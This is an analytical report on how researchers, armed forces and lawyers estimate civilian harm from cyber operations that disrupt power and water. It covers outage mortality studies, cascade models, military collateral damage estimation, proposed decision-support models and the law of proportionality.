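People also adapted by using generators and batteries and by planning their days around scheduled power cuts. The Ukrainian government opened thousands of heated public shelters with electricity. These measures may have prevented many deaths, but without a mortality estimate nobody can say how many.

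### Which findings apply to a cyber operation

Failed ventilators, carbon monoxide, stopped lifts and closed pharmacies would endanger people after a cyberattack too. The New York and Iberian blackouts are the closest parallels, because the power failed without warning and came back without extensive rebuilding. But both happened in mild or warm weather, so they are a poor guide to a winter outage.

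The deaths in Texas and Puerto Rico include some that a cyber operation would not cause. Ice on the roads killed people in Texas, and the hurricane flooded houses, blocked roads and damaged clinics besides cutting off power. On the other hand, people usually have a few days' warning of a hurricane and can buy water and batteries, but victims of a cyberattack could not prepare this way. No study measures the net effect of these differences.

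The length of these outages is the feature that applies least well to cyber operations. Damaged power stations and lines take weeks or months to repair, and in Ukraine Russia often struck them again. The cyber-caused outages in Ukraine whose length is known lasted two days at most. A forecaster who applies the death rates from Puerto Rico or Iraq to a cyber operation therefore assumes that the operation would cause physical damage or prevent repairs for a long time. No cyberattack on a civilian grid is known to have done either.

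There is much less evidence about water than about electricity. Power and water failed together in Puerto Rico and Texas, and Iraq lost clean water amid hunger, displacement and war. Downer and colleagues' study of nursing homes is one of the few to separate the effects of losing water from those of losing power. It found no significant difference in deaths at homes that lost only water, but there may have been too few deaths to detect one. The finding is of little use for estimating deaths in a town that loses water for several weeks, which none of the attacks on American utilities in 2026 is known to have caused.

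## Can models predict how a failure spreads from one system to another?

Computer models can reproduce the general pattern of past blackouts, including how often very large ones occur. Predicting how a particular failure will spread is much harder, and most models estimate only lost electricity or lost money. Forecasters can use death rates from past outages to estimate deaths only if they can predict which services will fail, where and for how long.

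### Simulating the flow of power

When a power line fails, the electricity it was carrying shifts immediately to other lines. If that overloads another line, the second line disconnects and its load shifts too. Power-flow simulations model this process. An engineer enters the layout of the grid, the demand at each point, the output of each power station and the limits of the lines, then specifies a starting failure. The program recalculates the flows, disconnects whatever is overloaded and repeats until nothing more fails. It then reports how much demand the grid can no longer supply. Simple versions leave out rapid swings in voltage and frequency. All versions model only the grid itself, so they represent a hospital or pumping station just as demand.

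A failure on 10 August 1996 split the grid of western North America into four parts and cut off 7.49 million customers. In *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999) entered the known sequence of events into the region's standard model, which utilities had assembled from their own data, but the simulated grid stayed stable. They then changed how the model represented several power stations, a long-distance link and customers' demand on a summer Saturday, when air conditioners and irrigation pumps were running. After these changes, the simulation closely matched the recordings. The engineers could adjust the model until it matched because they knew what had happened, and nobody can do that before an event.

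In 2016 a working group of the IEEE, the professional association of electrical engineers, examined how to test simulations of cascading blackouts. The group, which included Bialek, Ciapessoni and Cirio, warned that a model that matches one past blackout may not be right about another. A cascade depends on many thresholds, so a power line that just holds in one simulation may trip in a very similar one. Even a real grid can respond differently to similar failures on different days.

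The group suggested comparing the statistics of many simulated and real blackouts instead. One simulator, run on a model of the western US grid, reproduced the sizes of historical blackouts reasonably well. Real blackout sizes have a heavy tail, meaning that very large blackouts are more common than conventional risk methods predict. A model that captures this can help a regulator estimate how often a region will suffer a large blackout, but the planner of an operation needs to predict one blackout on one day. Accuracy also seems to be worst for the largest cascades. When engineers compared a fast simulator with a more detailed model of the Italian grid, the two agreed well on the early failures and poorly on the later ones.

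A model can also leave out the mechanism by which a failure spreads. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, point out that studies of cascades usually follow overloaded lines. In the April 2025 blackout, the failure spread through rising voltage as one power plant after another disconnected, so a simulation built around overloads would have missed it. ENTSO-E called the blackout the first of its kind in continental Europe.

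### Linking one network to another

Power-flow simulations describe one system. Physicists have tried to describe the dependence between systems with much simpler models, in which each network is made of points joined by links. The best known appeared in *Nature* in 2010. An earlier version, *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009), describes a power network and a communication network of equal size. Every power station needs one computer to control it, and every computer needs one power station to supply it.

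In the model, some points in one network fail at random, and their partners in the other fail with them. Any point cut off from the main connected part of its network also stops working and disables its partner, which may cut off others. This repeats until both networks settle or collapse. The model uses the number of links at each point and the share of points that fail at the start to calculate the share still working at the end.

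A single network with random links falls apart when the share of surviving points drops below 1/*k*, where *k* is the average number of links per point. For two linked networks of this kind, the threshold is about 2.46/*k*. With an average of four links per point, a single network can lose 75 percent of its points before it collapses, but the linked pair only 39 percent. The pair also collapses suddenly, with about 31 percent of the points still working together just before the threshold and almost none just beyond it.

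This result suggests that connecting infrastructures is dangerous, but it leaves out electricity, distance, time, repair and backup power. Later work has questioned it on several of these grounds. *Are Percolation Transitions always Sharpened by Making Networks Interdependent?* (2011) showed that linking two networks does not always make the collapse more abrupt. Many real networks have links mostly between neighbours, and these may behave more like regular lattices. *Percolation in real interdependent networks* (2015) found that the collapse is gradual when the two networks share most of their links, and gave examples of real systems that do.

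Models based only on a power grid's layout can miss how a failure spreads, because the next component to fail may be hundreds of miles from the last. *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack, 2010) compared measures based only on layout with blackout sizes from a model of cascading failure. In individual simulations, the two were only mildly correlated.

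Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, then tested whether more links between networks make cascades worse. They linked a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 points to an invented communication network and let 5 percent of the points fail at random. In a model like Buldyrev's, every additional link between the networks worsened the cascade. When they also simulated the power flows, additional links usually helped, because operators could see overloads and reduce supply or demand before the cascade spread.

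Whether the links helped or did harm depended largely on what the model assumed would happen to communications when the power failed. Links helped if the communication equipment had batteries, and still helped if it failed in proportion to the local loss of power. They did harm only in an extreme version, in which the failure of a communication point immediately shut down the power supply there. Korkali and colleagues simulated random failures, so their results don't show what happens when an intruder has also disabled the communications.

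Records of real failures give some support to the critics. Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues (2009), in *Empirical Findings on Critical Infrastructure Dependencies in Europe*, analysed a database of more than 2,375 serious incidents reported in the news. They found that fewer sectors set off cascades than many models suggest, and that the press hardly ever reported cascades in which two systems made each other's failures worse. Journalists may not notice such a loop, or may describe it as a single blackout, so its rarity in the news is only weak evidence that it is rare in practice.

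### From lost service to lost money

Economists have long used tables that show how much each industry buys from every other. Yacov Haimes, an engineer at the University of Virginia, and his colleagues adapted this method to disruptions from 2001 onwards. Santos (2006), in *Inoperability input‐output modeling of disruptions to interdependent economic systems*, describes its central quantity, inoperability, as the percentage of a system's intended production that a disruption affects. For each industry *i*, the model sets

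*q*ᵢ = *c*ᵢ + Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ *q*ⱼ

where *q*ᵢ is the industry's total inoperability, *c*ᵢ is the part that the event causes directly, and *a*ᵢⱼ is how strongly a loss in industry *j* affects industry *i*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that water supply loses 0.4 percentage points of output for each point that electricity loses, and electricity loses 0.1 for each point that water loses. If an accident removes 20 percent of electricity output, the equations give a final loss of 20.8 percent for electricity and 8.3 percent for water. Multiplying each percentage by the value of the industry's normal output gives the loss in money.

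The model needs only published economic data and covers a whole economy at once. But its coefficients usually come from payments between industries, which are a poor measure of need. For example, a hospital cannot do without electricity, even though it spends only a small part of its budget on it. The basic version also leaves out stored supplies, spare capacity and the ability to switch suppliers, although later versions add some of these.

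A study that traced NotPetya's losses through company accounts found that the harm stopped at the disabled firms' direct customers, whereas the basic model would have predicted losses all the way along the supply chain. This is only a partial check on the model, because the study measured the profits of listed firms. A model meant for whole industries might still do better at predicting total output.

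### Predicting severity from the first failures

Machine-learning researchers have recently tried to avoid the slow simulations by training programs on thousands of simulated cascades to estimate the outcome of a new one from its first few steps. Biswas and Naeini (2026), in *Foundation Models Meet Power Grid Topology for Cascade Prediction*, combined a small language model with a neural network that accounts for the grid's layout. They simulated 30,000 cascades on each of two standard test grids, with 118 and 300 connection points. Each cascade began with two failed lines, and the program had to sort it into one of four classes by the share of lines that eventually failed.

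After four steps, the program had an F1 score of 0.94 on the smaller grid and 0.92 on the larger one. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a program misses cases or raises false alarms. A random forest, a much older and simpler method, did equally well on the smaller grid but reached only 0.79 on the larger one. On the larger grid, the hardest class to predict was also the one of most interest for forecasting harm, cascades in which more than 60 percent of the lines failed. The new program scored 0.80 on these after four steps and 0.91 after eight.

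Biswas and Naeini also trained the program on the smaller grid and applied it to the larger one, where it classified 72 percent of cascades correctly. Always guessing the most common class would have been right 44 percent of the time, so some of what the program learned carried over. Giving it 1,000 labelled cascades from the larger grid raised its accuracy to 83 percent. For a real grid, those examples would almost certainly have to come from a simulator too. All of North America has about 13 blackouts a year of more than roughly 300 megawatts, according to the IEEE group, so collecting 1,000 would take more than 75 years.

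*Physics-Informed Graph Neural Jump ODEs for Cascading Failure Prediction in Power Grids* (2026) likewise used standard test grids. Its program estimates the share of demand that goes unserved, which is closer to what a forecaster of harm needs than a count of failed lines. High accuracy can mean little in this field. Only 1.4 percent of the links in the study's 118-point grid fail in a given scenario, so a program that always predicted no failure would be correct for 98.6 percent of links.

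Neither study tested its program on recorded blackouts from a real grid, so the scores measure how well each program imitates a simulator, including the simulator's mistakes. Biswas and Naeini's simulator spreads failures only through overloaded lines, so a program trained on it would have had no examples of a cascade like the Iberian one. More powerful AI would not remove this limit unless it also had better data. Predictions from early signs are possible only after a cascade has started, so they may give operators time to contain the damage but can't help a planner decide whether to launch an operation.

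### Missing data, improvising operators and untested backups

Infrastructure owners often do not know what their systems depend on, as Sutter Health's doctors discovered during NotPetya. The official expert panel on the Iberian blackout also had significant difficulty getting good data from several Spanish distribution and generation companies, according to ESIG's slides *Blackout in Spain and Portugal*. ENTSO-E afterwards recommended closer data exchange among power companies. An outsider planning an attack would have less access than the panel and no legal power to request data.

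Human operators make the spread of a failure harder to predict because they can worsen it or limit it. Bialek and colleagues list blackouts in 2003, 2006 and 2011 that grew partly because operators lacked an adequate picture of what was happening. Operators can also stop a cascade by acting at the right moment, and crews in Ukraine and Minnesota shortened outages by working equipment by hand. Simulations usually give operators fixed rules or leave them out, so they miss improvisation, such as when someone remembers an old valve or phones a retired colleague.

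Backup systems are hard to model because their condition matters more than whether they exist. A register may list a generator without showing whether its fuel is fresh or whether it has ever run for two days. *How hazard-related disruptions become system-wide crises* (Bahmani, 2026) reviewed 43 cascading disasters between 1980 and 2025 and found that connected systems repeatedly lacked a fallback. The review excluded war and sabotage, so cascades from a cyber operation may differ from the ones it covered, which followed storms, earthquakes and accidents.

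### Scenarios that state casualties

Most published scenarios do not estimate deaths. In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge imagined a cyberattack that left 93 million Americans without power. They put the cost to the US economy at $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. They also predicted a rise in mortality but did not estimate its size.

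Earthquake planners do estimate casualties. The US Geological Survey's 2008 ShakeOut scenario estimated that a magnitude 7.8 earthquake in southern California would kill about 1,800 people. Planners make such estimates partly with Hazus, the US government's program for estimating disaster losses. Hazus estimates how many people are in each kind of building and how badly the shaking damages it, then applies a death rate for each level of damage. Its manual excludes deaths from other causes, such as when a power failure stops a respirator. The method works for collapsing buildings because engineers can relate damage to injury, but it omits the kind of harm that a cyber operation is most likely to cause.

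In 2023 Brian Stone and colleagues estimated how many people would die if a blackout struck three American cities during a heatwave. They simulated the heatwave with and without a blackout, calculated how hot homes would become, and applied a relation between temperature and mortality. Across the three cities, the blackout more than doubled the estimated rate of heat deaths. Each step rests on measurements, which makes this the most transparent estimate of its kind described here. The last step is probably the weakest, because researchers know most about deaths in heatwaves when homes kept their electricity, and a blackout would make many homes hotter. The total also depends on how many people would leave for somewhere cooler.

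The much larger estimate that losing the power grid could kill about 90 percent of Americans has a much weaker basis. At a congressional hearing in 2008, a member cited a novel in which that many die after an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion destroys the grid. William Graham, who chaired the official commission on that threat, replied that the figure was in the right range. He reasoned that a rural economy without modern infrastructure might support about 30 million people, a tenth of the population at the time. His calculation estimates how many people the land could feed if nobody ever repaired anything, and it doesn't model how a failure spreads or how a government would respond. People still cite the figure in arguments about protecting the grid.

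None of these casualty figures have been tested against a real event. When researchers checked the Harvard team's projection for Iraq, they found it was too high by more than a factor of two.

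## How do armed forces estimate collateral damage, and do their methods fit cyber operations?

Armed forces use collateral damage estimation to predict unintended civilian harm before an attack. For bombs and missiles, Western armed forces share a standard method that combines the distance at which a weapon can hurt people with the number of people likely to be within that distance. Code has no equivalent of either figure. Researchers have proposed substitutes since 2012 but have hardly tested them, and armed forces keep whatever methods they use for cyber operations mostly secret.

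### Five steps for a bomb

The United States developed the method, and many NATO countries adopted it. The European Union's military staff adapted NATO's version for EU missions in the European External Action Service's *Avoiding and Minimizing Collateral Damage in EU-led Military Operations Concept* (2016). Larsson lists the five steps of the European version. Planners (1) confirm that the target is valid and look at its surroundings, (2) make a general assessment that accounts for the target's size, (3) choose a weapon and work out its effects, (4) refine the result, and (5) estimate casualties. They complete more steps as the risk to civilians rises, so a depot in open desert may need only the first, while an office on a crowded street may need all five. According to slides by ISMLLW (2024), an international society for military law, estimates made in the field go only as far as the third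 step.

The two figures come from tables. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction for US forces, identifies tables of "collateral effects radius" as the method's foundation. They give the distance from the point of impact within which each weapon could harm civilians or damage buildings. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, works on the population density tables. Stripped down to its core, the calculation is

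people at risk ≈ π*r*² × *d*

where *r* is the radius and *d* is the number of people per unit of area. Suppose, with invented figures, that a weapon has a radius of 50 metres, which covers about 7,850 square metres. If there are four people per 1,000 square metres, about 31 are at risk. If the area consists of offices that are nearly empty at night, an attack at 2 a.m. may put fewer than one person at risk on average. The full method also allows for factors such as the direction of the attack and the setting of the fuse. US forces still learn it this way, and a course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) includes the radius tables and a worksheet for estimating casualties.

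Even for bombs, the estimate is rough. NATO's method leaves out people who are only passing through the area, according to ISMLLW. Planners may also misidentify the target, which a legal study cited by Figueiredo found was the leading cause of civilian harm in US operations that used the method. Defense Daily quoted a proposal to recalibrate the method if it systematically underestimated civilian casualties. Forces can also revise the method from experience, as the Joint Chiefs did in 2015 to include lessons from the wars in Iraq, Afghanistan and Libya and the campaign against Islamic State.

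Commanders weigh the estimate against the military advantage of an attack, as the rule of proportionality requires. CICDE (2014), the French armed forces' centre for joint doctrine, describes the method as a tool to support decisions, not a restrictive framework. The estimate also affects who makes the decision. In an EU mission, a commander who cannot bring the expected damage below the level approved in advance must ask the next higher command, and the request may go up to a committee of member states' representatives. French doctrine ties each level of the estimate to an approving authority, typically a more senior one when the expected harm is higher.

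### Why code has no blast radius

Tests on a firing range are a useful guide to what a bomb will do in a city, because its effects depend largely on the bomb itself. The effects of code depend much more on the network it enters, as NotPetya's uneven damage showed, so testing it on one network reveals little about another. Physical distance is also a poor guide, since a hospital group in Pennsylvania was more exposed to NotPetya than a Kyiv office without the infected accounting program.

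Population density fails for a related reason. The tables give the number of people near the point of impact, but a stopped pump harms the utility's customers, who may live 40 kilometres away. Planners could count customers instead, but no published table shows which services would stop or for how long.

Armed forces already estimate some harms that can reach people far from an explosion. The Joint Chiefs assign specialist agencies to estimate the danger from chemical or radioactive clouds, from contaminated water and soil, and from flooding if an attack damages a dam. Engineers can estimate these harms because gas and water obey known physical laws. They can't use such laws to work out how a clinic depends on a laboratory's computers, so someone has to investigate each case.

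Official guidance recognises harm from weapons that do not explode. The European External Action Service warns that electronic warfare can disrupt civilian communications or medical equipment. The 2015 US instruction has an appendix on estimating collateral damage from "information related capabilities", a term that covered cyber operations in US doctrine at the time.

Approval rules are harder to apply when nobody can put a number on the expected harm. If a decision goes to a senior commander only when expected harm passes a threshold, an operation whose harm is unknown may be decided at a lower level because no estimate passes the threshold. French doctrine avoids this for dual-use objects, which serve both civilians and armed forces, such as many power stations. According to Figueiredo, French forces typically place these objects in the highest category in advance, so strategic command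 must approve taking one off the list of protected sites. This rule would also work for a cyber operation against a power grid, because it depends on the target and not on a forecast.

### Early proposals for cyber operations

In September 2024 Larsson searched five academic databases for research on collateral damage from cyber operations and found 716 results, including duplicates. After screening these, following up references and adding three papers he already knew, he had 74 relevant papers. Legal work was the largest group. Research on estimating the damage was scarce and full of qualifications. Only seven papers covered more than one of his six categories in any depth, and none used economic methods to predict damage while an operation was still being planned.

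Larsson's review included only peer-reviewed papers in English, so it leaves out most military reports. He also sorted the papers alone, so the results may reflect his own view of what counts as relevant. But the imbalance is probably real. Lawyers have written a great deal about what a commander must do with an estimate of civilian harm, and few researchers have worked on how to produce one.

In 2012, Fanelli and Conti made one of the earliest proposals for estimating collateral damage from cyber operations. According to Larsson, they divide an operation's effects into dimensions, such as time, geography and the logical layout of networks, and rate each on a scale from worse to better. The planner supplies the ratings, which form a profile of the operation but do not estimate how many people it would harm. The profile could help a planner compare two versions of the same operation, because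 the version that lasts longer or reaches further gets a worse rating. A planner who did not know how far the code would spread would have to guess the rating for reach.

Romanosky and Goldman argued in 2017 that conventional estimation is ineffective for cyber operations, because effects on computers and the machinery they control are much harder to predict. They instead suggested a short series of questions that they thought could help police as well as armed forces. One question asks the planner for a new estimate of the range of effects on data and computer systems. Larsson praises the approach as simple and robust, but points out that answering this question would require another model, much larger and more complex than the series of questions itself.

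Also in 2017, Bertoli and Marvel classified the causes of collateral damage instead of estimating its size. They reduced an earlier list to four interacting factors. Their worked example comes from outside cyber operations, and Larsson found nobody who had applied their scheme to a real cyber operation. In 2019, Orye and Maennel adapted a US questionnaire into qualitative questions for planners to consider before an attack. A questionnaire can remind a planner to ask whether a hospital uses the network, though it doesn't provide the answer. Planners can still learn something about the risk from how often they have to answer "unknown".

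Larsson concluded that few, if any, of the methods proposed for targeting and damage assessment had been tested in simulations or against real data. In principle, researchers could test a method on a past operation by giving planners the information that was available beforehand, asking them to use the method, and comparing their answers with what happened. Larsson suggested a similar test that would compare two or more models in a simulated scenario.

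### A fuzzy-logic model and its four judges

The most developed proposal comes from the Netherlands. In *Decision support model for effects estimation and proportionality assessment for targeting*, Maathuis, Pieters and van den Berg (2020) set out to build a model that estimates an operation's effects and assesses whether it would be proportionate. They drew on five past operations, including Stuxnet, the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid and NotPetya, and on interviews with 40 Dutch, German and American commanders in 2016 and 2017.

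Their model uses fuzzy logic, a way of reasoning with vague terms. Ordinary logic treats a statement such as "this room is warm" as true or false, whereas fuzzy logic gives it a degree of truth between 0 and 1. A common method makes the degree rise in a straight line from 0 at a lower limit *l* to 1 at a middle value *m*, then fall back to 0 at an upper limit. On the rising side,

degree = (*x* − *l*) / (*m* − *l*)

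In fuzzy logic, a statement can be partly true. If "warm" rises evenly from 0 at 16°C to 1 at 20°C, a room at 18°C is warm to degree 0.5. Rules of the form "if this and that, then the other" combine these values, and the program turns the result back into a number. The method suits subjects with few data because experts can state rules in words without estimating probabilities.

The model has three layers. In the first, the planner describes the operation through 11 inputs, such as its aim, the kind of target, how well defended the target is and whether it connects to civilian systems. The model uses these to estimate the type and probability of the effects. The second layer sorts the effects into military advantage, collateral damage and harm to the attacker's own side. The third classifies the operation as proportional or disproportional.

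All 11 of the model's inputs are categories, and none is a number of people or a length of time. The outputs don't include a number of deaths either. The model therefore can't distinguish a two-hour blackout in May from a four-day one in January unless the planner allows for the difference when choosing the categories. The planner also has to know whether the target connects to civilian systems, which was the hardest thing to find out in the case of NotPetya.

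In April 2019 four military experts judged two invented counter-terrorism cases. In the first, a coalition wants to stop a terrorist drone carrying explosives towards a president giving a speech. The operation would make the drone fly at random, so it might come down on somebody else. Three experts thought this disproportionate and one thought it proportionate. In the second, terrorists hold a cargo ship loaded with chemical agents, and the coalition would keep it in port by temporarily shutting down a civilian fuel pump. All four thought this proportionate. The model's result matched the majority view in both cases. Three experts called the model useful and the fourth was neutral.

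Maathuis and colleagues report an accuracy of between 75 and 100 percent, measured as the share of experts who agreed with the model in each case. In the drone case, no verdict could have scored more than 75 percent because the experts disagreed.

Two cases are also very few. A coin toss would match the majority in both one time in four. At the 5 percent level, and assuming the cases are independent, two matches rule out only a model that would agree with the majority in less than about 22 percent of cases. The model could therefore still disagree with the experts most of the time. The experts had also supplied the model's inputs for these cases, so an expert who thought an operation dangerous may have described it in terms that led the model to the same conclusion.

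Even hundreds of cases of agreement with experts would not show that the forecast of harm was right. The paper describes the model's estimates of the effects as correct, but the drone and the ship were fictional, so there was no real harm to compare them with. If experts overlook something, such as hospitals' dependence on an outside laboratory, a model that imitates them perfectly will repeat the error.

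The exercise did show that experts could describe an operation in the model's terms, that the verdicts made sense to them, and that the structure helped them think through the decision. Maathuis and colleagues present the model as a proof of concept and name the shortage of public data as its main limitation. The experts' discussion may have been more useful than the verdicts. When asked how to reduce the harm, they suggested moving the president's speech, or boarding the ship with the help of the port authorities. Both measures would make the cyber operation unnecessary, and a planner could think of them without estimating its collateral damage.

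### Later models start from the harm

Maathuis has since worked on models of proportionality for military operations in general. *Hybrid AI Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Scharringa, 2025) added a neural network that learns the boundaries of the fuzzy categories from examples. When choosing between proportional and disproportional, the program was right 72 percent of the time if collateral damage excluded psychological harm and 64 percent if it included it. With four possible verdicts, the figures were 61 and 68 percent respectively. These scores are modest, since a program that always picks the more common of two answers is right at least half the time.

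These models also forecast less than the 2020 one. They take the level of civilian injury and death as an input, so somebody has to estimate the harm before running the program. Larsson saw the same problem in an earlier probabilistic model by Maathuis and Chockalingam, in which the user rates the potential for collateral damage as high, medium or low. The user then makes the most important judgement while entering data, and advanced software may make the result look more credible than it is.

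*System Dynamics Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (Maathuis, 2026) applies rules drawn from experts to all 54 combinations of three levels of injury, three levels of death, damage to objects or none, and three levels of military advantage. Under these rules, 34 combinations were proportional when only physical harm counted, and 30 when psychological harm counted as well. Statistical tests on simulated runs found the difference highly significant, but this adds little, because the difference was already built into the rules and would become significant with enough runs. The result does show that the choice of which harms to count can change the verdict on the same facts. Maathuis leaves comparison with historical data to future work.

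### Could the secret methods be better?

Armed forces may have much better methods than these. Larsson thinks classified ones undoubtedly exist, and Defense Daily reports that the successor to the 2015 US estimation instruction is classified. Declassified documents show that US Cyber Command, which runs the American military's cyber operations, considered the standard targeting process in 2016 and rejected it as "optimized for lethal effects".

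Armed forces also have information that researchers lack. They can study a target's network for months, build a copy of it and test their code there. They have records of their own operations, including those that caused no collateral damage and never became public. Public cases overrepresent operations that went wrong, because people are more likely to notice them. The limits built into Stuxnet also suggest that careful planners can control at least some of an operation's effects.

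However, the 40 commanders whom Maathuis and colleagues interviewed in 2016 and 2017 said they needed support with targeting decisions. Maathuis wrote in her doctoral thesis, *Effects Assessment for Targeting Decisions Support in Military Cyber Operations* (2020), that models for assessing the effects of cyber operations did not yet exist. The Dutch defence ministry helped to pay for that research, which it would have had less reason to do if it already had a good method. This suggests that the Dutch forces lacked one at the time, but it is weaker evidence about the United States, which has a much larger cyber force and may not share its methods even with allies.

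Secret information probably helps most with the early steps of a forecast, such as whether the code will work and how far it will spread. It helps less with later steps, such as predicting deaths. An intelligence agency that has mapped a utility's network still doesn't know how many customers would die in a three-day outage. Even after an outage, researchers with complete death records produce estimates that differ several-fold.

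Doubts about the later steps apply to conventional attacks too. Figueiredo, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research writing in a personal capacity, found it unclear in 2026 how far military methods count indirect harm. Specialists generally understand the methods to concentrate on direct harm, but the methods are mostly classified, so some forces may count indirect harm without outsiders knowing. If a method designed for bombs leaves out indirect harm, a version adapted for cyber operations against utilities would probably miss most of the harm.

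### Lists, reviews and tracking

Some protective measures need no casualty forecast. The best known is the no-strike list, a register of places such as hospitals that forces must not attack. Forces also keep lists of targets they may attack only under certain restrictions. Figueiredo recommends that forces consider indirect harm when deciding what belongs on each list, and that they update both kinds of list with help from humanitarian organisations.

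No-strike lists would need changes to work for cyber operations. The US list records each site's function, location and outline. A list of hospital buildings would not have included hospital suppliers such as Nuance or Synnovis. A list also does not protect sites that code reaches by spreading on its own, as NotPetya reached Heritage Valley.

Figueiredo also recommends including engineers and public health specialists in planning, and having an independent group challenge the planners' assumptions. Both would help with cyber operations, where the planners may understand the software far better than the water supply. She also calls for regular review of targets that commanders have already approved. This may matter even more for cyber operations than for bombing, because an attacker may gain access to a network long before using it, and a clinic may have started to rely on that network in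 the meantime.

After an attack, forces can track the harm they caused. Most existing tracking systems concentrate on immediate deaths and injuries, but Figueiredo wants them to cover damage to infrastructure and its later effects. She also recommends that forces systematically compare expected harm with actual harm. Larsson similarly suggests that policy should require an estimate of collateral damage after each cyber operation. Over time, such comparisons would produce the record of past cases that forecasters now lack.

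Countries that endorsed a 2022 political declaration promised to collect and share data on the direct and indirect effects of their military operations in populated areas, but only for operations that use explosive weapons. The declaration therefore does not require them to count people harmed by a blackout that their own cyber operation caused.

Secrecy makes it harder to track civilian harm from cyber operations. An air force can often photograph a building it has bombed, but harm from an interrupted service shows up mainly in hospital files and death records, which the other side holds. A government that denies carrying out an operation would find it hard to request those records.

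## What harm must a commander count under the rule of proportionality?

The rule of proportionality requires a commander to estimate civilian harm before an attack, and it determines which kinds of harm count. Few governments dispute the rule itself, but they disagree about whether it covers a cyber operation that shuts down a power grid without breaking anything. Lawyers also disagree about how much of the harm that follows a blackout a commander must count.

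The rule appears in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the attacker should expect civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian property that, taken together, would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 also requires precautions in attack. Attackers must do everything feasible to check whether an attack would break the rule, choose methods that keep civilian harm low, and call the attack off if the harm turns out to be excessive. If several targets offer a similar advantage, attackers must choose the one that endangers civilians least. These duties apply even when the expected harm is not excessive.

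The rule also binds states that never ratified the Protocol, such as the United States and Israel, because it is part of customary law, which arises from what states do out of a sense of legal obligation. In 2017 a group of legal experts restated it for cyber operations as Rule 113 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a study sponsored by CCDCOE. They kept the treaty's wording but replaced "attack" with "cyber attack". The manual is not legally binding, but governments and lawyers often use it in their arguments.

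### Only in war, and only against military targets

The rule belongs to the law of armed conflict, so it does not apply in peacetime. Gill (2021) explains in *International humanitarian law applied to cyber-warfare* that two states are in an armed conflict when their forces clash or one occupies the other's territory. Fighting between a state and an organised armed group also counts if it is intense enough. Gill argued that no cyber operation had come close to starting an armed conflict by itself. Most ransomware therefore falls outside the rule. The criminals who attacked the hospital in Düsseldorf and the blood-testing company in London had no duty to weigh harm to patients against a military advantage, though they may have broken criminal law.

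The law of armed conflict can apply to Russia's operations against Ukraine's grid, because Russia has occupied Crimea since 2014. But even during a war, that law covers an operation only if it has some connection with the conflict. The Tallinn experts disagreed about how close the connection must be. Some thought it was enough for one side to direct the operation against the other, while others thought the operation also had to further the fighting.

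The rule also applies only to attacks on lawful targets. The Protocol allows attacks only on military objectives, meaning objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage. An attack on a water utility with no military role is therefore unlawful even if it harms hardly anyone. If a state at war with the United States was behind the July 2026 attacks on small American water systems, it could not justify them by the slight harm they caused.

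### When is a cyber operation an attack?

Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". Lawyers widely agree that an act can be violent because of its effects, so code counts as an attack if its users expect it to kill people or wreck machinery. They disagree about code that stops a system from working but leaves it physically intact.

Schmitt (2019), in *Wired Warfare 3.0*, described how the Tallinn experts, whose manual he edited, disagreed about when a loss of function counts as damage. A majority thought it does if someone must replace physical parts to restore function. Some would also include cases in which technicians have to reinstall the operating system or essential data. Others thought it enough that the system no longer works as designed. Most of the experts did not think that shutting down all email in a country would be an attack under existing law,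 however much it disrupted civilian life.

Israel takes one of the strictest positions on what counts as an attack. In its text on the Cyber Policy Portal, a UN database of national positions, it requires physical damage and considers "mere loss or impairment of functionality" insufficient. It points out that nobody has treated economic sanctions, seizure of property or certain kinds of electronic warfare as attacks in this sense. The Red Cross reasons that the rules exist to protect civilians, so it treats an operation designed to disable a computer or a network as an attack, whether the attacker uses a bomb or code.

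*International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, found that 24 states had mentioned the notion of attack in their published positions. Twelve took the wider view, six took the narrower one, and six had not settled the matter. France considers an operation an attack if the targeted equipment no longer provides its service, even temporarily. Japan gives the example of a medical institution that loses functionality, and Costa Rica thinks that encrypting data with ransomware could qualify. Since 2024, Austria, Colombia and Slovenia have published positions that take the wider view, and the Czech Republic has published one that takes the narrower view.

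These numbers make the division look clearer than it is. New Zealand accepts loss of functionality "equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack", meaning one using physical force. Biggio and Kastelic take this to mean permanent loss and put New Zealand on the narrower side. CCDCOE's legal toolkit, an online collection of legal analyses, lists it among the states that accept loss of function without physical damage. Most of the UN's 193 members have published no position on the question.

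Biggio and Kastelic imagine malware used against the control system of a grid that supplies two data centres, one military and one civilian. If the attacker expects fires, the operation is an attack under both the narrow and wide readings of the term. If the attacker expects to delete data without physical damage, only states that accept the wide reading would have to apply the rule of proportionality. The others would still have a duty to "take constant care" to spare civilians, but that duty sets no level of harm at which they must stop.

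The two readings differ less when people are likely to die. According to CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, states including Denmark, Norway and the United States count foreseeable indirect effects when deciding whether an operation is an attack. A cyber operation that cuts a hospital's electricity and is expected to kill patients in intensive care would therefore be an attack, even for a state such as Denmark that otherwise requires physical damage. Israel accepts that shutting off the power at a military airfield may be an attack if the attacker expects an aircraft to crash as a result.

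On the narrower reading, whether the rule applies depends partly on the forecast. A planner who expects a two-hour blackout and no deaths does not have to weigh the harm to civilians, and a planner who never thought about the hospital may reach the same conclusion. On the wider reading, any planner who intends to disable the grid must assess the harm. The narrower reading gives a careless planner an advantage over a careful one, which is a strong practical argument for the wider reading.

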